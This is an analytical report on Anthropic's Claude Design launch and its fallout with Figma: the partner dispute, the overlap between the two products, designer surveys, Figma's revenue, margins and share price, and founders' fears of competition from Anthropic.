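Nearly everything known about this comes from one article, The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners*, published on 11 June. Figma was due to take part in the April launch but dropped out after learning that the tool would compete with its own product, according to the summary in Shopifreaks' *Anthropic competes with the customers buying its AI models* (2026).

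OraCore's *Anthropic’s Claude Design launch exposed partner risk* adds that Anthropic had asked companies including Figma and Canva to be "partners" in the announcement, weeks before it revealed the product. OraCore attributes this to a report it doesn't name, probably The Information's, so the summaries are best counted as one piece of evidence.

If the account is right, Figma knew weeks ahead that a launch was coming and that Anthropic wanted Figma's name attached. But Figma doesn't seem to have clearly understood, at least at first, what the product would do. "Blindsided" is a strong word for a company that had been invited, but an invitation that left out the most important fact could feel worse than hearing nothing, because Figma might have ended up endorsing a competitor.

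How fair Field's complaint was depends mostly on how Figma found out:

- Anthropic may have described the product fully in its invitation. Figma would then have had weeks of notice, and the complaint would be hard to justify.
- Anthropic may have described it vaguely at first and in detail only later. Field's sentence would fit that well, since some of what Anthropic told Figma would have been candid and some not.
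- Figma may have learned from The Information's story about the tool in launch week. Anthropic would then have let a partner discover the conflict from the press.

The second possibility seems the most likely, because it explains why Figma agreed to take part and then withdrew. But it's unclear how the invitation was worded, who at Anthropic dealt with Figma, and when Figma withdrew, including whether that was before or after Krieger resigned on 14 April. If it was before, his resignation may have followed from a conflict that both companies already recognised.

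Anthropic could have raised the subject earlier, when its engineers worked with Figma's on Code to Canvas, but it may not yet have decided to turn Parrott's side project into a product.

### A wider change in what Anthropic tells customers

The Information also reported that Anthropic used to notify customers before introducing products that might compete with theirs, but no longer always does, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026). This may be the most useful detail in the report for judging Field's complaint, because a customer that had received such warnings, or knew that others had, could reasonably expect one even without a contract that required it. It is unclear whether Figma had ever received one.

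The practice also matters more as Anthropic enters more markets. The report listed 13 Anthropic tools for particular industries or kinds of work, beginning with Claude Code in February 2025. By May 2026 they included agents for financial services, Claude for Legal and Claude for Small Business. The legal and finance features competed with start-ups such as Harvey and Rogo, and Claude Code had overtaken the coding products Cursor and GitHub Copilot, according to Shopifreaks' summary.

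Suppliers have ordinary reasons for keeping launches quiet. A customer that knows what is coming can rush out a competing feature, and each extra person who knows makes a leak more likely. Anthropic would also have to decide which of its many customers, across many industries, counted as competitors. These are decent reasons for saying nothing, but much weaker ones for inviting a company to join a launch without clearly explaining what the product does.

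Another grievance in the report was cost. Anthropic's move to usage-based pricing had raised business customers' bills, so firms such as Uber had capped their employees' usage. A sudden price rise can damage trust in a supplier too, but it's unclear how much warning customers had of this one. Field's remark doesn't suggest he was thinking of cost.

### Anthropic's side

According to Konrad, Anthropic hadn't expected a quarrel with Figma. The reported invitation to appear in the announcement fits with that, since Anthropic would have been unlikely to invite Figma if it expected a fight over the product. Anthropic may have assumed that Figma would see Claude Design as it had seen Claude Code in February, as another source of drafts to finish on Figma's canvas.

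Anthropic said something similar in public. On launch day, it told TechCrunch that Claude Design was for people who weren't starting from a design tool and needed to turn an idea into something visual quickly (*Anthropic launches Claude Design, a new product for creating quick visuals*). It also said the product was meant to complement Canva, not replace it.

That statement was about Canva, and it's less convincing when applied to Figma, because designers and product managers are central to Figma's business. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that both groups were already using Claude Design. Designers were turning static mock-ups into interactive prototypes, and product managers were sketching how a feature would work and passing the result to Claude Code.

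Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered Field's remark directly, and it didn't immediately reply when PYMNTS asked about The Information's report. Krieger doesn't seem to have given his own account either, so the evidence about what notice Figma got comes largely from a report whose summaries present Figma as the party that lost out.

### Why Canva took part

The launch announcement listed Canva, which makes software for presentations, social media posts and other graphics, as a place to send finished work. In Canva's own press release, its chief executive, Melanie Perkins, said she was excited to extend the company's platform through the collaboration.

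Canva and Anthropic had worked together for about two years. Canva connected its software to Claude in July 2025, and by the launch millions of people had made Canva designs in Claude conversations, according to The Next Web's *Canva becomes the design layer inside Claude with new Anthropic partnership*. In January 2026 the companies added a way to apply a company's brand rules automatically.

The Next Web also reported that Claude Design used Canva's Design Engine to create its visuals. Canva's technology is probably used mainly at the export stage. At the same time, Canva was introducing HTML import so people could edit Claude's web pages by dragging and dropping.

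Canva therefore had enough notice to prepare a press release, a quotation from its chief executive and a matching feature. Anthropic evidently told at least one design company about the product in advance, so a general policy of secrecy can't explain what happened with Figma. Either Anthropic told the two companies different things, or it told them much the same thing and they reacted differently.

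Figma and Canva had good reason to react differently. Canva gained new documents, because anyone who sent it a draft from Claude would then edit, share and publish it there. Canva described this in its press release as turning "AI-generated content into real, usable work", with Claude producing the rough version and Canva the finished one.

Figma had less to gain from the same role. With Code to Canvas, Figma was where people worked on an interface between its first version and the finished code. Claude Design let them do that work without leaving Anthropic's products.

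Canva also took a risk. The Next Web pointed out that AI tools might eventually produce finished visuals on their own, in which case Canva would have helped teach its customers to start their designs elsewhere. With 265 million monthly users and $3.5 billion in revenue in 2025, it was perhaps large enough to take the risk. Its cooperation is evidence that a design company could find the launch acceptable, but it doesn't show that Figma was wrong to refuse.

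### What Field has said since

Field was more guarded in public. Stratechery interviewed him on 22 June, eleven days after The Information's report, and asked whether he had felt "pretty betrayed", particularly with an Anthropic executive on his board. "It's complicated," he replied. "Let's put it that way." He didn't repeat or withdraw the accusation, and he didn't argue when the interviewer suggested the move had been easy to foresee.

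Field spoke more openly about Anthropic's strategy. The interviewer asked whether Claude Design was to be expected because AI labs had no choice but to sell products directly to users. Field compared Anthropic with OpenAI, which he said had released products in every area before making hard choices, such as pulling back on its video product Sora to concentrate on code. He called this "very respectable". He thought Anthropic was going through a similar pattern and said "we'll see what lasts and what ends up persisting."

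That was a mild answer from someone who had questioned Anthropic's candour two months before. Field had obvious reasons to be careful, since he ran a listed company that still bought models from Anthropic and was about to open its annual conference. Still, he could easily have said that Anthropic should have stayed out of design, and he instead suggested that it might not keep working on design for long.

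## Does Claude Design do the same job as Figma?

Claude Design does part of Figma's job. The two products overlap most in first drafts and clickable prototypes, which both can now make from a written request. Figma is much stronger at maintaining a large design system and letting a whole team edit one file. Figma also added AI tools during 2026, which increased the overlap.

| Task | Claude Design | Figma | Overlap |
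|---|---|---|---|
| Early ideas | Wireframes and many variants from a description | Whiteboards, hand drawing, Figma Make, an AI agent | Large |
| Clickable prototypes | Working web pages | Screens linked by hand, or working code from Make | Large |
| Slides and marketing pages | Web pages, PDFs and emails, with decks now in Claude Slides | Figma Slides and Figma Sites | Moderate |
| Precise interface design | Dragging, resizing and aligning, with prompts for the rest | Full drawing tools | Small |
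| Maintaining a design system | Imports and applies one | Stores one and lets people edit it | Small |
| Many people editing at once | Basic and sometimes unreliable | Figma's original strength | Small |
| Handoff to engineers | Sends work to Claude Code and to services such as Vercel | Lets coding agents, including Claude Code, read the design | Large |

Parrott uses Claude Design every day for early ideas, for example to make 15 versions of a flow and collect colleagues' reactions. Designers have long done this kind of work in Figma. Claude Design, including its prototypes, makes a bigger difference to product managers and founders, who may not be able to draw an interface but can describe one or upload a photo of a paper sketch.

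For slides and marketing pages, Claude Design competes with Canva and PowerPoint at least as much as with Figma. In one example on Anthropic's product page, a business owner looks for the weakest sales month in the accounts, plans a promotion and makes the graphics in Canva. That owner may never have needed Figma.

Professional designers do most of the precise interface work, and they have less reason to switch from Figma. Figma stores shapes as vectors, which are points and curves that a designer can move directly. Field told Stratechery that code is harder to reshape this way because edits have to respect its structure. He and Parrott both consider prompting a poor way to finish a layout. Parrott recommends making final decisions about size and alignment by hand, and Figma has more tools for that.

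Claude Design mostly works from design systems that somebody has already built. A company still needs somewhere to decide, for example, which of its four blue buttons is the right one, and many companies use Figma for that. But Claude Design can also import components from code, so a company that keeps its approved components in code can use Claude Design without Figma.

### Figma's own AI tools

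Figma Make, which turns prompts into apps, was already similar to Claude Design. In May 2026 Figma added an agent that works directly on the canvas. A user describes a change, and the agent makes or edits ordinary Figma layers while colleagues watch or work beside it. Several agents can run at once, according to The Next Web's *Figma builds its own AI assistant that can design alongside you*. The founders of the tool-lending app from earlier could have one agent redraw the postcode screen while another drafts the error messages. Figma says it fine-tuned the underlying models, giving them extra training on design work.

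Figma announced more at Config, its annual conference, in June. The Decoder's *Figma bets on human judgment at Config 2026* describes these main additions:

- Code Layers put working code next to drawn designs on the canvas. A user can import code from GitHub, drag out an editable design, adjust it and turn it back into code.
- Make can load a team's production code and submit changes as pull requests, which are proposed edits that engineers review before accepting.
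- Motion adds a timeline for animating parts of a design.
- Users can describe a visual effect, such as frosted glass, and the agent creates it with adjustable controls, much as Claude Design makes sliders.
- Teams can save an agent's instructions as a "skill". One example checks designs for text that is hard to read against its background and suggests approved colours.
- People can also create small plugins by prompting, and can search colleagues' work with agents for prompts to reuse.

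Yuhki Yamashita, Figma's chief product officer, argued that code belongs on the shared canvas because teams exploring ideas there don't have to worry about the code's quality (The Next Web, in *Figma adds code layers to the canvas*). Parrott gave a similar reason for keeping Claude Design separate from Claude Code. Both companies want people to try things before engineers make them robust.

Figma made Motion free on every plan but put Code Layers, three-dimensional transforms and the agent in its whiteboard and slide products on a waiting list, according to Design Buddies' *Config 2026 recap + what to do as a designer*. The Make update was also in beta. Most customers therefore still had to wait for the features that brought Figma closest to real code. The accounts of Config rely heavily on Figma's own presentation, and Figma paid for The Decoder's travel, so they are better evidence of what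 Figma is trying to build than of how well it works.

### What designers were using in 2026

The largest surveys closed before Claude Design came out, so they can't show how many designers use it, but Claude was already common in designers' work. In UX Tools' *State of Prototyping* (2026), 82.6% of 1,478 designers and other builders used Figma every week. Claude came second with 50.8%, followed by ChatGPT with 48.2%, Claude Code with 38.4% and Figma Make with 34.8%. At least a third of the respondents must have used both Figma and Claude weekly.

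UX Tools collected the survey answers between 14 March and 6 April through its newsletter, social media and sponsors, so it probably attracted people who like trying new tools. When asked to pick three areas to put time into over the next year, 64% of respondents chose AI coding and 21.3% chose canvas design tools. They may expect to need the canvas less, or they may just already know how to use it.

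A second survey, Designer Fund's *AI in Design 2026*, produced with the venture firm Foundation Capital, similarly found that 91% of more than 900 designers used AI for design work at least weekly, up from 54% a year earlier. They regularly used an average of seven AI tools, up from three. *The AI Design Toolstack Shakeup*, a post by Magic Patterns, which sells a competing design tool, puts the share using Claude at 78% and ChatGPT at 65%.

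Figma's role among these tools seems to have changed. *2026 年 AI 設計報告* (michelle0519, 2026), which summarises the same survey, reports that designers treat Figma as a "scalpel" for refining what AI has made, or as a canvas for first ideas before they move into code. This account is second-hand, but it fits the UX Tools result, since someone who only refines AI drafts in Figma still counts as a weekly user. Weekly use can therefore stay high even as people do less of their work in Figma.

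Some evidence suggests that designers still do much of the middle part of their work without AI. Emami (2026), in *AI Tool Adoption and Loyalty among Product, Industrial, and UX/UI Designers*, surveyed 337 designers and divided their work into four phases. Among interface designers, the estimated share using AI fell from 87.2% when defining the problem to 43.9% when developing a solution. ChatGPT was the leading tool. Defining the problem comes before anyone draws a screen, so the higher figure doesn't show that AI is taking over the early work of drawing screens. It's unclear when the designers answered, so the figures may be out of date.

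Okta, a company that makes login software, found no standard AI workflow among 150 designers at an event in Bangalore. The designers mentioned using Claude for research, ideas, structure and code, and some used Figma Make as their main AI design tool. Since their habits vary this much, one product is unlikely to have replaced the rest already.

### Is Claude Design a complement?

At launch, Anthropic described Claude Design as a complement to Canva, and parts of its current product page fit that description. For example, an executive at Miro, the online whiteboard company, describes receiving early concepts from Claude Design for teams to develop together.

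Other parts of the page are harder to reconcile with it. Anthropic advertises its AI for "every type of design work" and tells the user, "You're the designer, start to finish." An executive at Vercel, which hosts websites, says designers and developers can take a first concept to a polished interface and then put it online through Vercel. They don't need Figma for any of those steps. Claude Design complements Miro, Canva and Vercel by giving them more material to work with. Figma isn't on the list of destinations, and Claude Design more often replaces a step that used to happen on its canvas.

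Parrott more precisely calls Claude Design "one click above product design", meaning that people use it for visuals that mainly communicate or explore an idea. This fairly describes what the tool does well, and it explains why someone making a pitch might not mind the lack of version history.

But it doesn't distinguish Claude Design much from Figma. Parrott's examples include exploring a new design for the Claude Design editor with two teammates, which is product design by any normal definition. He recommends Claude Design for collaboration and early agreement, which are also reasons people who aren't designers open Figma files. He expects the most important work to move earlier in the process as models get better at building software. If he's right, Anthropic will benefit from having a tool one click above product design, and Figma has reason to worry.

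### Field's case for the canvas

Field thinks people need to express ideas directly as well as through prompts. For example, the exact curve of an animated movement is hard to describe in words but easy to drag. He also worries about people accepting whatever a model produces. "Is the AI using you, or are you using the AI?" he asked in the Stratechery interview. Because models learn from existing work, he expects them to produce typical designs, and he thinks the designs that stand out will come from people who push away from what is typical.

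Field also argues that someone who builds alone with AI can get "tunnel vision" and become attached to the one idea they have polished. If five designers do this and then meet, each defends a different direction and the group gets stuck. He says he hears about this from design leaders everywhere. A shared canvas lets the group see many rough ideas at once, before anyone has spent a week on one.

Designer Fund's survey gives this some independent support. In 2026, 20% of respondents said AI had reduced collaboration, up from 5% the year before, and several described spending more time prompting alone and less time talking to teammates. These respondents are still a minority, and their answers don't prove that Figma's canvas solves the problem. Claude Design can also produce the breadth Field wants, since Parrott routinely asks for ten options, but it does much less to help five people discuss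 them in the same file.

Field also says better models help Figma. In his view, AI lets many more people create things, and when software is cheap to make, companies have to compete on design. He thinks that even if all work on models stopped, software makers would need about five years to turn what the models can already do into products. Figma can use models from several suppliers, so it doesn't have to build the best one itself.

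This is plausible, but better models also improve Claude Design and reduce the need to correct designs by hand, which is part of what Figma offers. At Config, Field joked that models which solve advanced mathematics can't centre an element on a web page, and The Decoder reported that he thinks they don't understand aesthetics. He expects this to last because a proof is right or wrong, while designers can argue about a screen for hours, which makes it harder to train a model on good design. It may still be possible, since the FigmaEval benchmark shows that designers' preferences can at least be measured. Field's argument about teams is stronger because it would still hold if models became excellent at visual design.

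### Is the canvas an answer to an older problem?

Robin Cannon (2026), in *What does Figma do next?*, thinks Figma may be defending the wrong thing. He recalls that the pressure inside IBM to move from Sketch to Figma was stronger than for any other product he'd seen. Sketch could still draw shapes well, but Figma won because it made it much easier for designers, engineers and managers to coordinate.

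Cannon then argues that a drawing of an app on a canvas represents the real product, which is code. Teams needed the drawing because building the product to see whether it worked was expensive. AI makes building much cheaper, especially when an agent has access to the company's components, rules and engineering limits. The hard part is then telling the agent which components are approved and which source to trust when the documents, the code and the Figma file conflict. Cannon calls this an infrastructure problem and thinks a canvas doesn't solve it.

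On this view, Code to Canvas was a step backwards, because it turned something real into a picture so that people would return to Figma. Cannon published the essay on 23 June, the day before the Config keynote. Code Layers partly address his criticism, since real code can now sit on the canvas and be exported as code. He might still object that Figma wants everything to pass through its canvas. He accepts that teams need somewhere to compare and criticise designs, and suggests Figma could become a place to inspect working software and see where it departs from the design system.

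His argument also counts against Claude Design, which is another canvas people use before the real product exists, although what they see there is already code. Some designers skip both Figma and Claude Design.

Edwin Morris, a designer at the trading firm Jane Street, uses Claude instead of Figma at least some of the time. In *I design with Claude more than Figma now*, which Jane Street published in February 2026, he describes writing down a problem and a proposal, then having Claude build the feature in the company's codebase. One prototype let users write database queries by describing what they wanted. Morris used it for days, changed his mind about details dozens of times, and then submitted the working feature. He wrote that the occasions when he needed Figma had "fallen off a cliff" in two months, but he still designed some new apps there first.

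Morris also found a drawback. When his engineering colleagues received a finished feature, it was no longer clear whether they could question the idea or should only check the code. He now adds a note saying that the prototype is a proposal. Field describes a similar problem, and Morris ran into it even though he likes the new method and the engineers work down the hall.

Larger teams have made similar changes. Ioana's *how design gets done in 2026, part 3* (2026) describes Protodash, an internal tool at the payments company Stripe that uses the company's real components to give a designer or product manager a realistic prototype in about two minutes. In at least one project, engineers treated the prototype as the authoritative version. At Fin, the software company formerly called Intercom, every designer met the head of design's request to put code into the live product within a quarter.

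Ioana chose these companies because they were unusually advanced, and they have strong engineering teams. The figures from wider surveys are lower but still large. In the survey for Designer Fund and Foundation Capital's *Craft* (2026), half of the designers had put AI-generated code into a live product, including 68% at early-stage companies and 33% at publicly traded ones. Big companies, which are more likely to have elaborate design systems in Figma, seem to be moving more slowly. In UX Tools' survey, 37.7% of respondents used no AI-generated code of this kind.

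Designers' move into code may threaten Figma more than Claude Design does. The move began earlier and affects experienced designers as well as beginners. Anthropic gains from it when those designers use Claude Code.

### Replacing Figma or getting there first

To replace Figma at a large company, Claude Design would have to store the company's design system, keep old versions of files, and reliably let dozens of people edit together. It doesn't do these things well enough yet, and the surveys contain no evidence that designers are leaving Figma in large numbers.

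But Anthropic can take business from Figma without replacing it. Suppose a product manager wants to show colleagues an idea for a new settings page. A year or two ago, she might have asked a designer for a mock-up, opened the Figma file to comment on it, and eventually needed a paid seat to make changes herself. Now she can make the page in Claude and share a link. Even if every designer at the company keeps using Figma, Figma loses the seat she would have bought. This matters because most of Figma's monthly users aren't designers, and 40% of the designers in Designer Fund's survey said product managers and engineers were contributing more to design.

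Figma's own researchers have produced the best evidence on who benefits from this kind of tool. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 50 product designers and 50 product managers. Everyone had to make three changes to a social media app in Figma: create a dark version, add an item to a menu, and make a comment panel that opens with a click. Half of each group could use Figma Make, and the other half edited by hand. An outside research firm ran the sessions.

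Among people who finished the tasks, those with Make took about 20% less time on average. Product managers gained the most. They saved almost 23 minutes, or 35%, over all three tasks, and Make raised their chance of completing the comment panel by 38 percentage points. Designers were clearly faster only on the comment panel. Their total saving was seven and a half minutes in one analysis, which was barely statistically significant, and about three minutes in another, which could easily be chance.

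Participants had a picture of the finished design to copy, so the trial left out deciding what to make. The time savings are also a little hard to interpret because Make changed who managed to finish. Stewart and colleagues didn't test Claude Design, which might do better or worse. Still, if prompting helps product managers much more than designers, Anthropic and Figma will probably compete hardest for product managers. Claude Design has an obvious advantage with them because many already have Claude open for other work.

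## How have Figma's business and its dealings with Anthropic fared since?

Figma's sales have grown faster since Claude Design came out than they did in 2025, and existing customers are spending more. But AI features have made the business more expensive to run, and Figma's shares closed on 4 December about 13% below their price just before the launch. Figma and Anthropic still seem to work together, although Figma is moving some of its AI work to its own model.

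### Faster growth, then some slowing

The first-quarter numbers below come from Figma's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to regulators, and the second-quarter numbers come from the results Figma (2026) announced on 5 August. The third-quarter numbers come from *Figma (NYSE:FIG) Releases Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Expectations By $0.32 EPS* (Williams, 2026). Claude Design came out in the third week of the second quarter.

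| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Net dollar retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | about $274 million | 38% | above 130% |
| Q4 2025 | $303.8 million | 40% | 136% |
| Q1 2026 | $333.4 million | 46% | above 130% |
| Q2 2026 | $370.1 million | 48% | 136% |
| Q3 2026 | $391.4 million | 43% | 131% |

Figma has also raised its 2026 revenue forecast three times. It predicted growth of 30% in February, 35% in May and 39% in August, according to MBI Deep Dives' *Figma 2Q'26* (2026). In November it predicted just under $1.5 billion, or growth of about 42%. Figma would be unlikely to keep raising its forecast if it were quickly losing customers to a new competitor.

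Year-over-year growth is slow to reflect recent changes, though. Figma's revenue rose 11% from the first quarter to the second and 6% from the second to the third, and its forecast implies a rise of about 3% in the fourth. Figma's forecasts have been cautious (third-quarter revenue was $16 million above the top of its range), so the real slowdown will probably be milder.

Revenue might well slow like this if Claude Design were gradually taking business from Figma, but it might also slow for reasons unrelated to Anthropic. For example, Figma has changed its prices, and its managers expect the effects to continue until the first quarter of 2027.

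Figma was still gaining large customers at the end of June. It had 15,964 customers paying more than $10,000 a year, up 34% from a year before, and 1,635 paying at least $100,000, up 46%. These counts slightly overstate the number of companies because Figma treats divisions of one company as separate customers if it bills them separately.

### What retention would and wouldn't reveal

Net dollar retention measures how much a group of existing customers spends now compared with a year ago. Figma takes the customers who were paying more than $10,000 a year at the earlier date and divides what they pay now by what they paid then.

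Suppose Figma had four such customers, each paying $25,000, for a total of $100,000. A year later, one has left, one has cut its spending to $20,000, one still pays $25,000, and one now pays $86,000. The new total is $131,000, so net dollar retention is 131%, the same as Figma's in the third quarter. That figure looks excellent even though half of the customers left or cut their spending.

A retention rate of 131% is therefore good evidence that Figma's larger customers, taken together, are spending much more, but weaker evidence about the people Claude Design suits best. The rate excludes a founder who drops a $500 subscription, because he or she spends too little to be included, and anyone who makes a first prototype in Claude and never signs up for Figma. If a product manager at a large company no longer needs a seat, the loss appears only as slightly slower growth, which other teams'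 purchases can easily hide.

The measure also lags because Figma assumes that any agreement due to expire in the next twelve months will be renewed on the same terms. A customer that decided in May to leave could still count in full in September if its contract ran until the following spring. The third quarter ended less than six months after the launch, so many annual contracts hadn't yet come up for renewal.

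One small warning sign on Figma's balance sheet is that deferred revenue barely changed between the end of March and the end of June, when it was $627 million. It had grown by $26.5 million in the same three months of 2025. Deferred revenue is mostly money that customers have paid or owe for service they haven't yet received, so customers may have become less willing to commit in advance. But Figma may also have been selling more things that it bills for as people use them.

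To measure how much Claude Design has hurt Figma's business, we would need to know how fast Figma would have grown without it. Even perfect data on which customers left and which stayed wouldn't show that. AI has probably brought Figma customers as well as competitors, since more people now make apps and websites, and Figma reports only the combined result.

### What AI costs Figma

Figma sells AI use in credits, which customers spend on requests to Make or the Figma agent. The second quarter was the first full quarter in which it charged for them. By the end of June, over 80% of customers paying more than $10,000 a year were using credits every week, although Figma calculates this from the busiest week of the quarter. In the third quarter, consumption of paid credits rose two and a half times.

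Each request also costs Figma money, whether it pays a supplier such as Anthropic or runs a model itself. In the first quarter, the direct costs of providing its service were $68.7 million, 3.5 times those of a year earlier, while revenue grew by less than 50%, so gross margin fell from 91% to 79%. It rose to 84% in the second quarter, perhaps because customers had begun paying for credits.

Gross margin then fell again, from 85% in the second quarter to 82% in the third on an adjusted basis, which leaves out pay in shares and a few other items. Figma said this was partly because it covered the cost of running its agent before the general launch.

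Some coverage has made Figma's AI spending look larger than it was. The Next Web's *Figma grew 48% and raised its outlook* illustrated the expense of AI with Figma's second-quarter research and development spending, which had more than doubled to $167.3 million, and its operating loss of $117.3 million. But about two-thirds of the increase in research and development spending was stock compensation, which many technology companies start to record as a large expense once they go public. Stock compensation across the whole company was $147.6 million, more than the operating loss.

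Figma's adjusted operating margin, a more useful measure here, fell from 16% in the first quarter to 10% in the second, when Figma also paid for its Config conference, and was 12% in the third. In August, Figma raised its revenue forecast by $40 million but kept its profit forecast at $125 million to $135 million. MBI Deep Dives suggested that investors might see the extra sales as "empty calories". In November, Figma raised its profit forecast too, to between $158 million and $163 million.

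Figma has decided to keep spending, giving customers more AI credits at the same price. Its chief financial officer, Praveer Melwani, told CNBC that this might reduce revenue in the near term (EconoTimes' *Figma Expands AI Credits at Current Prices as Shares Fall 7%* (2026)). Competition from Claude is a plausible reason, since even users on its free plan can now make designs.

### Most of the share-price fall came first

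The table compares Figma's share price with $20.32, its close on the day before Claude Design came out.

| Date | Price | Compared with the eve of the launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 peak | above $140 | about seven times as high |
| 18 February 2026 | about $23 | +13% |
| 16 April | $20.32 | |
| 17 April (launch) | $18.90 | −7% |
| 28 August | $29.79 | +47% |
| 15 October | $22.63 | +11% |
| 4 November | $22.13 | +9% |
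| 5 November | $18.65 | −8% |
| 4 December | $17.70 | −13% |

The prices for 28 August and 15 October are averages from share sales by a Figma executive and a director. The 5 November price is from during the trading day and comes from Earnings Feed's *FIG*.

Figma's shares had lost about 85% of their peak value before Claude Design launched. Part of the fall came as the first-day trading frenzy faded, and part came from a wider sell-off in software stocks, which wiped out more than $285 billion of market value in February alone, according to Fortune (2026). Investors may have been anticipating products like Claude Design, but they were selling many other companies' shares for similar reasons.

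Figma's shares recovered after the launch, rallying on good first-quarter results. By late August they were almost 50% higher than before Claude Design, despite falling about 16% in after-hours trading on 5 August, when investors reacted to AI costs and a forecast of slower growth. On that day's earnings call, Field also announced that chief product officer Yuhki Yamashita and chief marketing officer Sheila Vashee were leaving.

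Figma's share price then fell by about a quarter between late August and mid-October. Investors may have grown more worried about Anthropic, which was folding Claude Design into its main app at the time and opened it to free users on 8 October. The timing alone is poor evidence of this, though, because many other things were also moving software shares that autumn.

Figma's shares next fell sharply on 5 November, the day after its third-quarter results. Reports of the size of the fall differ, as they did on launch day. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Figma Drops 10% After Filing Q3 2026 Results With the SEC* (2026) measured the 10% from that morning's opening price of $20.90, but the fall from the previous day's close was nearly 16%. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, apparently lost 3.9% the same day, so the wider market's decline explains part of Figma's.

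Figma's shares fell by about 41% in 2026 up to 4 November, while the S&P 500 rose by 12%. But nearly all of that gap had opened by launch day, when Figma was already down by about 49% and Adobe by about 30%.

Shares in other software companies, including Adobe, Salesforce, ServiceNow and Intuit, also slipped after Figma's August results. In late October, shares in ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office work, fell 27% even though the company had grown by a fifth and raised its forecast. Anthropic's design tool can hardly explain that drop. Investors seem to have been questioning how much of every software company's income would survive AI, and Figma was one of the more exposed companies.

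### Field's confidence and Figma's warnings

Field has stayed optimistic in public. When Figma announced its August results, he said that as code becomes a commodity, "the opportunity ahead of us has only grown".

Figma is more pessimistic in its legal disclosures. In the quarterly report it filed in May, it listed "competitive developments in AI" and its possible inability to respond to them among its main risks. It also warned that outside AI agents working on or through its platform "may circumvent our pricing and packaging models" and increase its costs.

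The warning about agents matters because Figma charges mostly by the seat. If Claude Code can read a design and rebuild a screen on the canvas, one employee with an agent may do work that used to need several paid seats. But Figma presents agents' use of its platform as a success. Its MCP server, which lets agents read and edit designs, reached about a million weekly users in the third quarter, and usage tripled in three months. That growth helps Figma if agents bring new people to the canvas, but hurts it if they replace paying users.

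Many software companies have added similar warnings. The Information counted 27 that had described AI agents as a competitive risk in their filings so far in 2026, up from seven in the same period of 2025. They included HubSpot, which sells marketing software, and Workday, which sells personnel and finance software. The companies worried that customers could use agents to copy their apps or pull data out of them. Some of their chief executives, like Figma's, had been playing down the danger in public.

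The contrast is real but easy to overstate. A chief executive describes what he expects to happen, while a company's lawyers list what could go wrong, partly because shareholders can sue over undisclosed risks. Once a few companies mention a new danger, others have a reason to do the same. The jump from seven to 27 shows that worry about agents spread quickly, but it doesn't show that agents had taken any of these companies' customers. Figma's worry was not a reaction to Claude Design, since the company had already given shareholders a similar warning about AI tools in February.

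### Do Figma and Anthropic still work together?

Figma and Anthropic still appear to work together, at least on products. Anthropic still lists the Figma connector in its directory of add-ons for Claude. Claude also evidently still works inside Figma, since the FigmaEval tests included Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model than any that existed at the launch.

Code to Canvas runs through the same fast-growing MCP server. The server's million weekly users include people with agents from every supplier, so it's unclear how many use Claude Code, or how many send anything from it to the canvas.

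Claude Design can import a design system from Figma but still has no listed way to send a finished design back, so a customer can move years of work from Figma to Claude Design more easily than the reverse. It's unclear which company, if either, decided against allowing exports to Figma.

The larger change is in the models behind Figma's own tools. The latest Claude model Figma is known to have added to Make is still Opus 4.6, which predates the launch. In August, Figma described its agent as "increasingly powered by Figma's first-party model". That model's share of the work doubled in the third quarter, and users reversed AI-generated changes less often. Melwani said Figma was open to using it wherever it could match other models' results faster or more cheaply.

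This doesn't necessarily mean that Figma is buying less from Anthropic. Suppose the in-house model's share of requests went from 10% to 20% while Figma's total AI use rose two and a half times. For every 100 requests before, 90 would have gone to outside models, and now 200 out of 250 would, which is more than double the volume. Figma hasn't published the real shares, or how it divides the outside work between Anthropic and others.

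The in-house model isn't good evidence of a grudge either. Before Claude Design launched, Figma was already worried about depending on outside models, and AI costs were reducing its margins. A cheaper model for routine work would have made sense even if Anthropic had never released a design product. The launch may have made the project more urgent, because Figma's payments for Claude now help fund a competitor.

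Figma's links with Codex and GitHub Copilot can't have been retaliation either, since both came before the launch.

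## Why do founders fear that Anthropic will take their customers?

Many software founders buy AI models from Anthropic, which could one day sell a similar product to their customers. Claude Design made that danger concrete, because Figma was a well-known company that had worked closely with Anthropic. Anthropic also has advantages over these founders that an ordinary competitor lacks, since it bills them for every request, sets the prices they pay, and decides which models they can use. Its contracts and price lists confirm most of these advantages, but it's much less clear that Anthropic has used them to take customers from the companies it supplies.

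### What the Wall Street Journal reported

The fear reached a wide audience in late July 2026, when the Journal published "A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley". Founders, software executives and AI researchers told the newspaper they had started turning to cheaper models after Anthropic released tools that competed with other companies' products, with Claude Design a leading example. Some founders and start-up executives called its launch a wake-up call, and some founders concluded that Anthropic might build tools to compete with them and take their customers.

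Sarah Sachs, head of AI at the note-taking company Notion, attended the event where Field questioned Anthropic's candour. She told the Journal on the record that the whole industry had learned a lot from the episode and that some companies "might have been overly trusting". She didn't say that Notion had lost any customers.

There is little evidence from named people. *抢伙伴业务、倡导封闭AI生态，硅谷掀起反Anthropic风潮* (2026), a detailed Chinese summary of the article by 凤凰网科技, names seven people, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Only Field and Sachs talk about competition with partners, and Field's remark came from people who had heard it. The other four are two academics, a start-up founder and an AI researcher, who discuss Anthropic's safety warnings, its opposition to rivals copying its models, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One of the academics, Kevin Bryan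 of the University of Toronto, defended Anthropic.

The summary doesn't name or count the founders who fear losing customers, and it gives no example of a customer who left one of them for Claude. Its only count of companies is the 70 or more that signed a letter supporting open-weight models, and a company could sign that letter without worrying about Claude Design.

Founders have a good reason to stay anonymous, since criticising a supplier they depend on could hurt their business. But readers can't tell whether the Journal spoke to five worried founders or fifty, so the article is decent evidence that the fear is real and weak evidence of how common it is.

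The fear existed before the Journal wrote about it. In May, the AI founder Lewis Liu described a meeting with the technology chief of a large financial institution, who was terrified that Claude would "devour all of us" (*Claude was the nice guy of AI*). The technology chief is anonymous too, and a bank is in a very different position from a software start-up. Liu's own company had just reduced its reliance on Claude, but mainly because customers complained that its product had become slow and inconsistent.

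Fear also doesn't necessarily stop companies from buying from Anthropic. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), published the same week as the Journal's article, business customers were still paying premium prices for Claude.

### Seeing which products are growing

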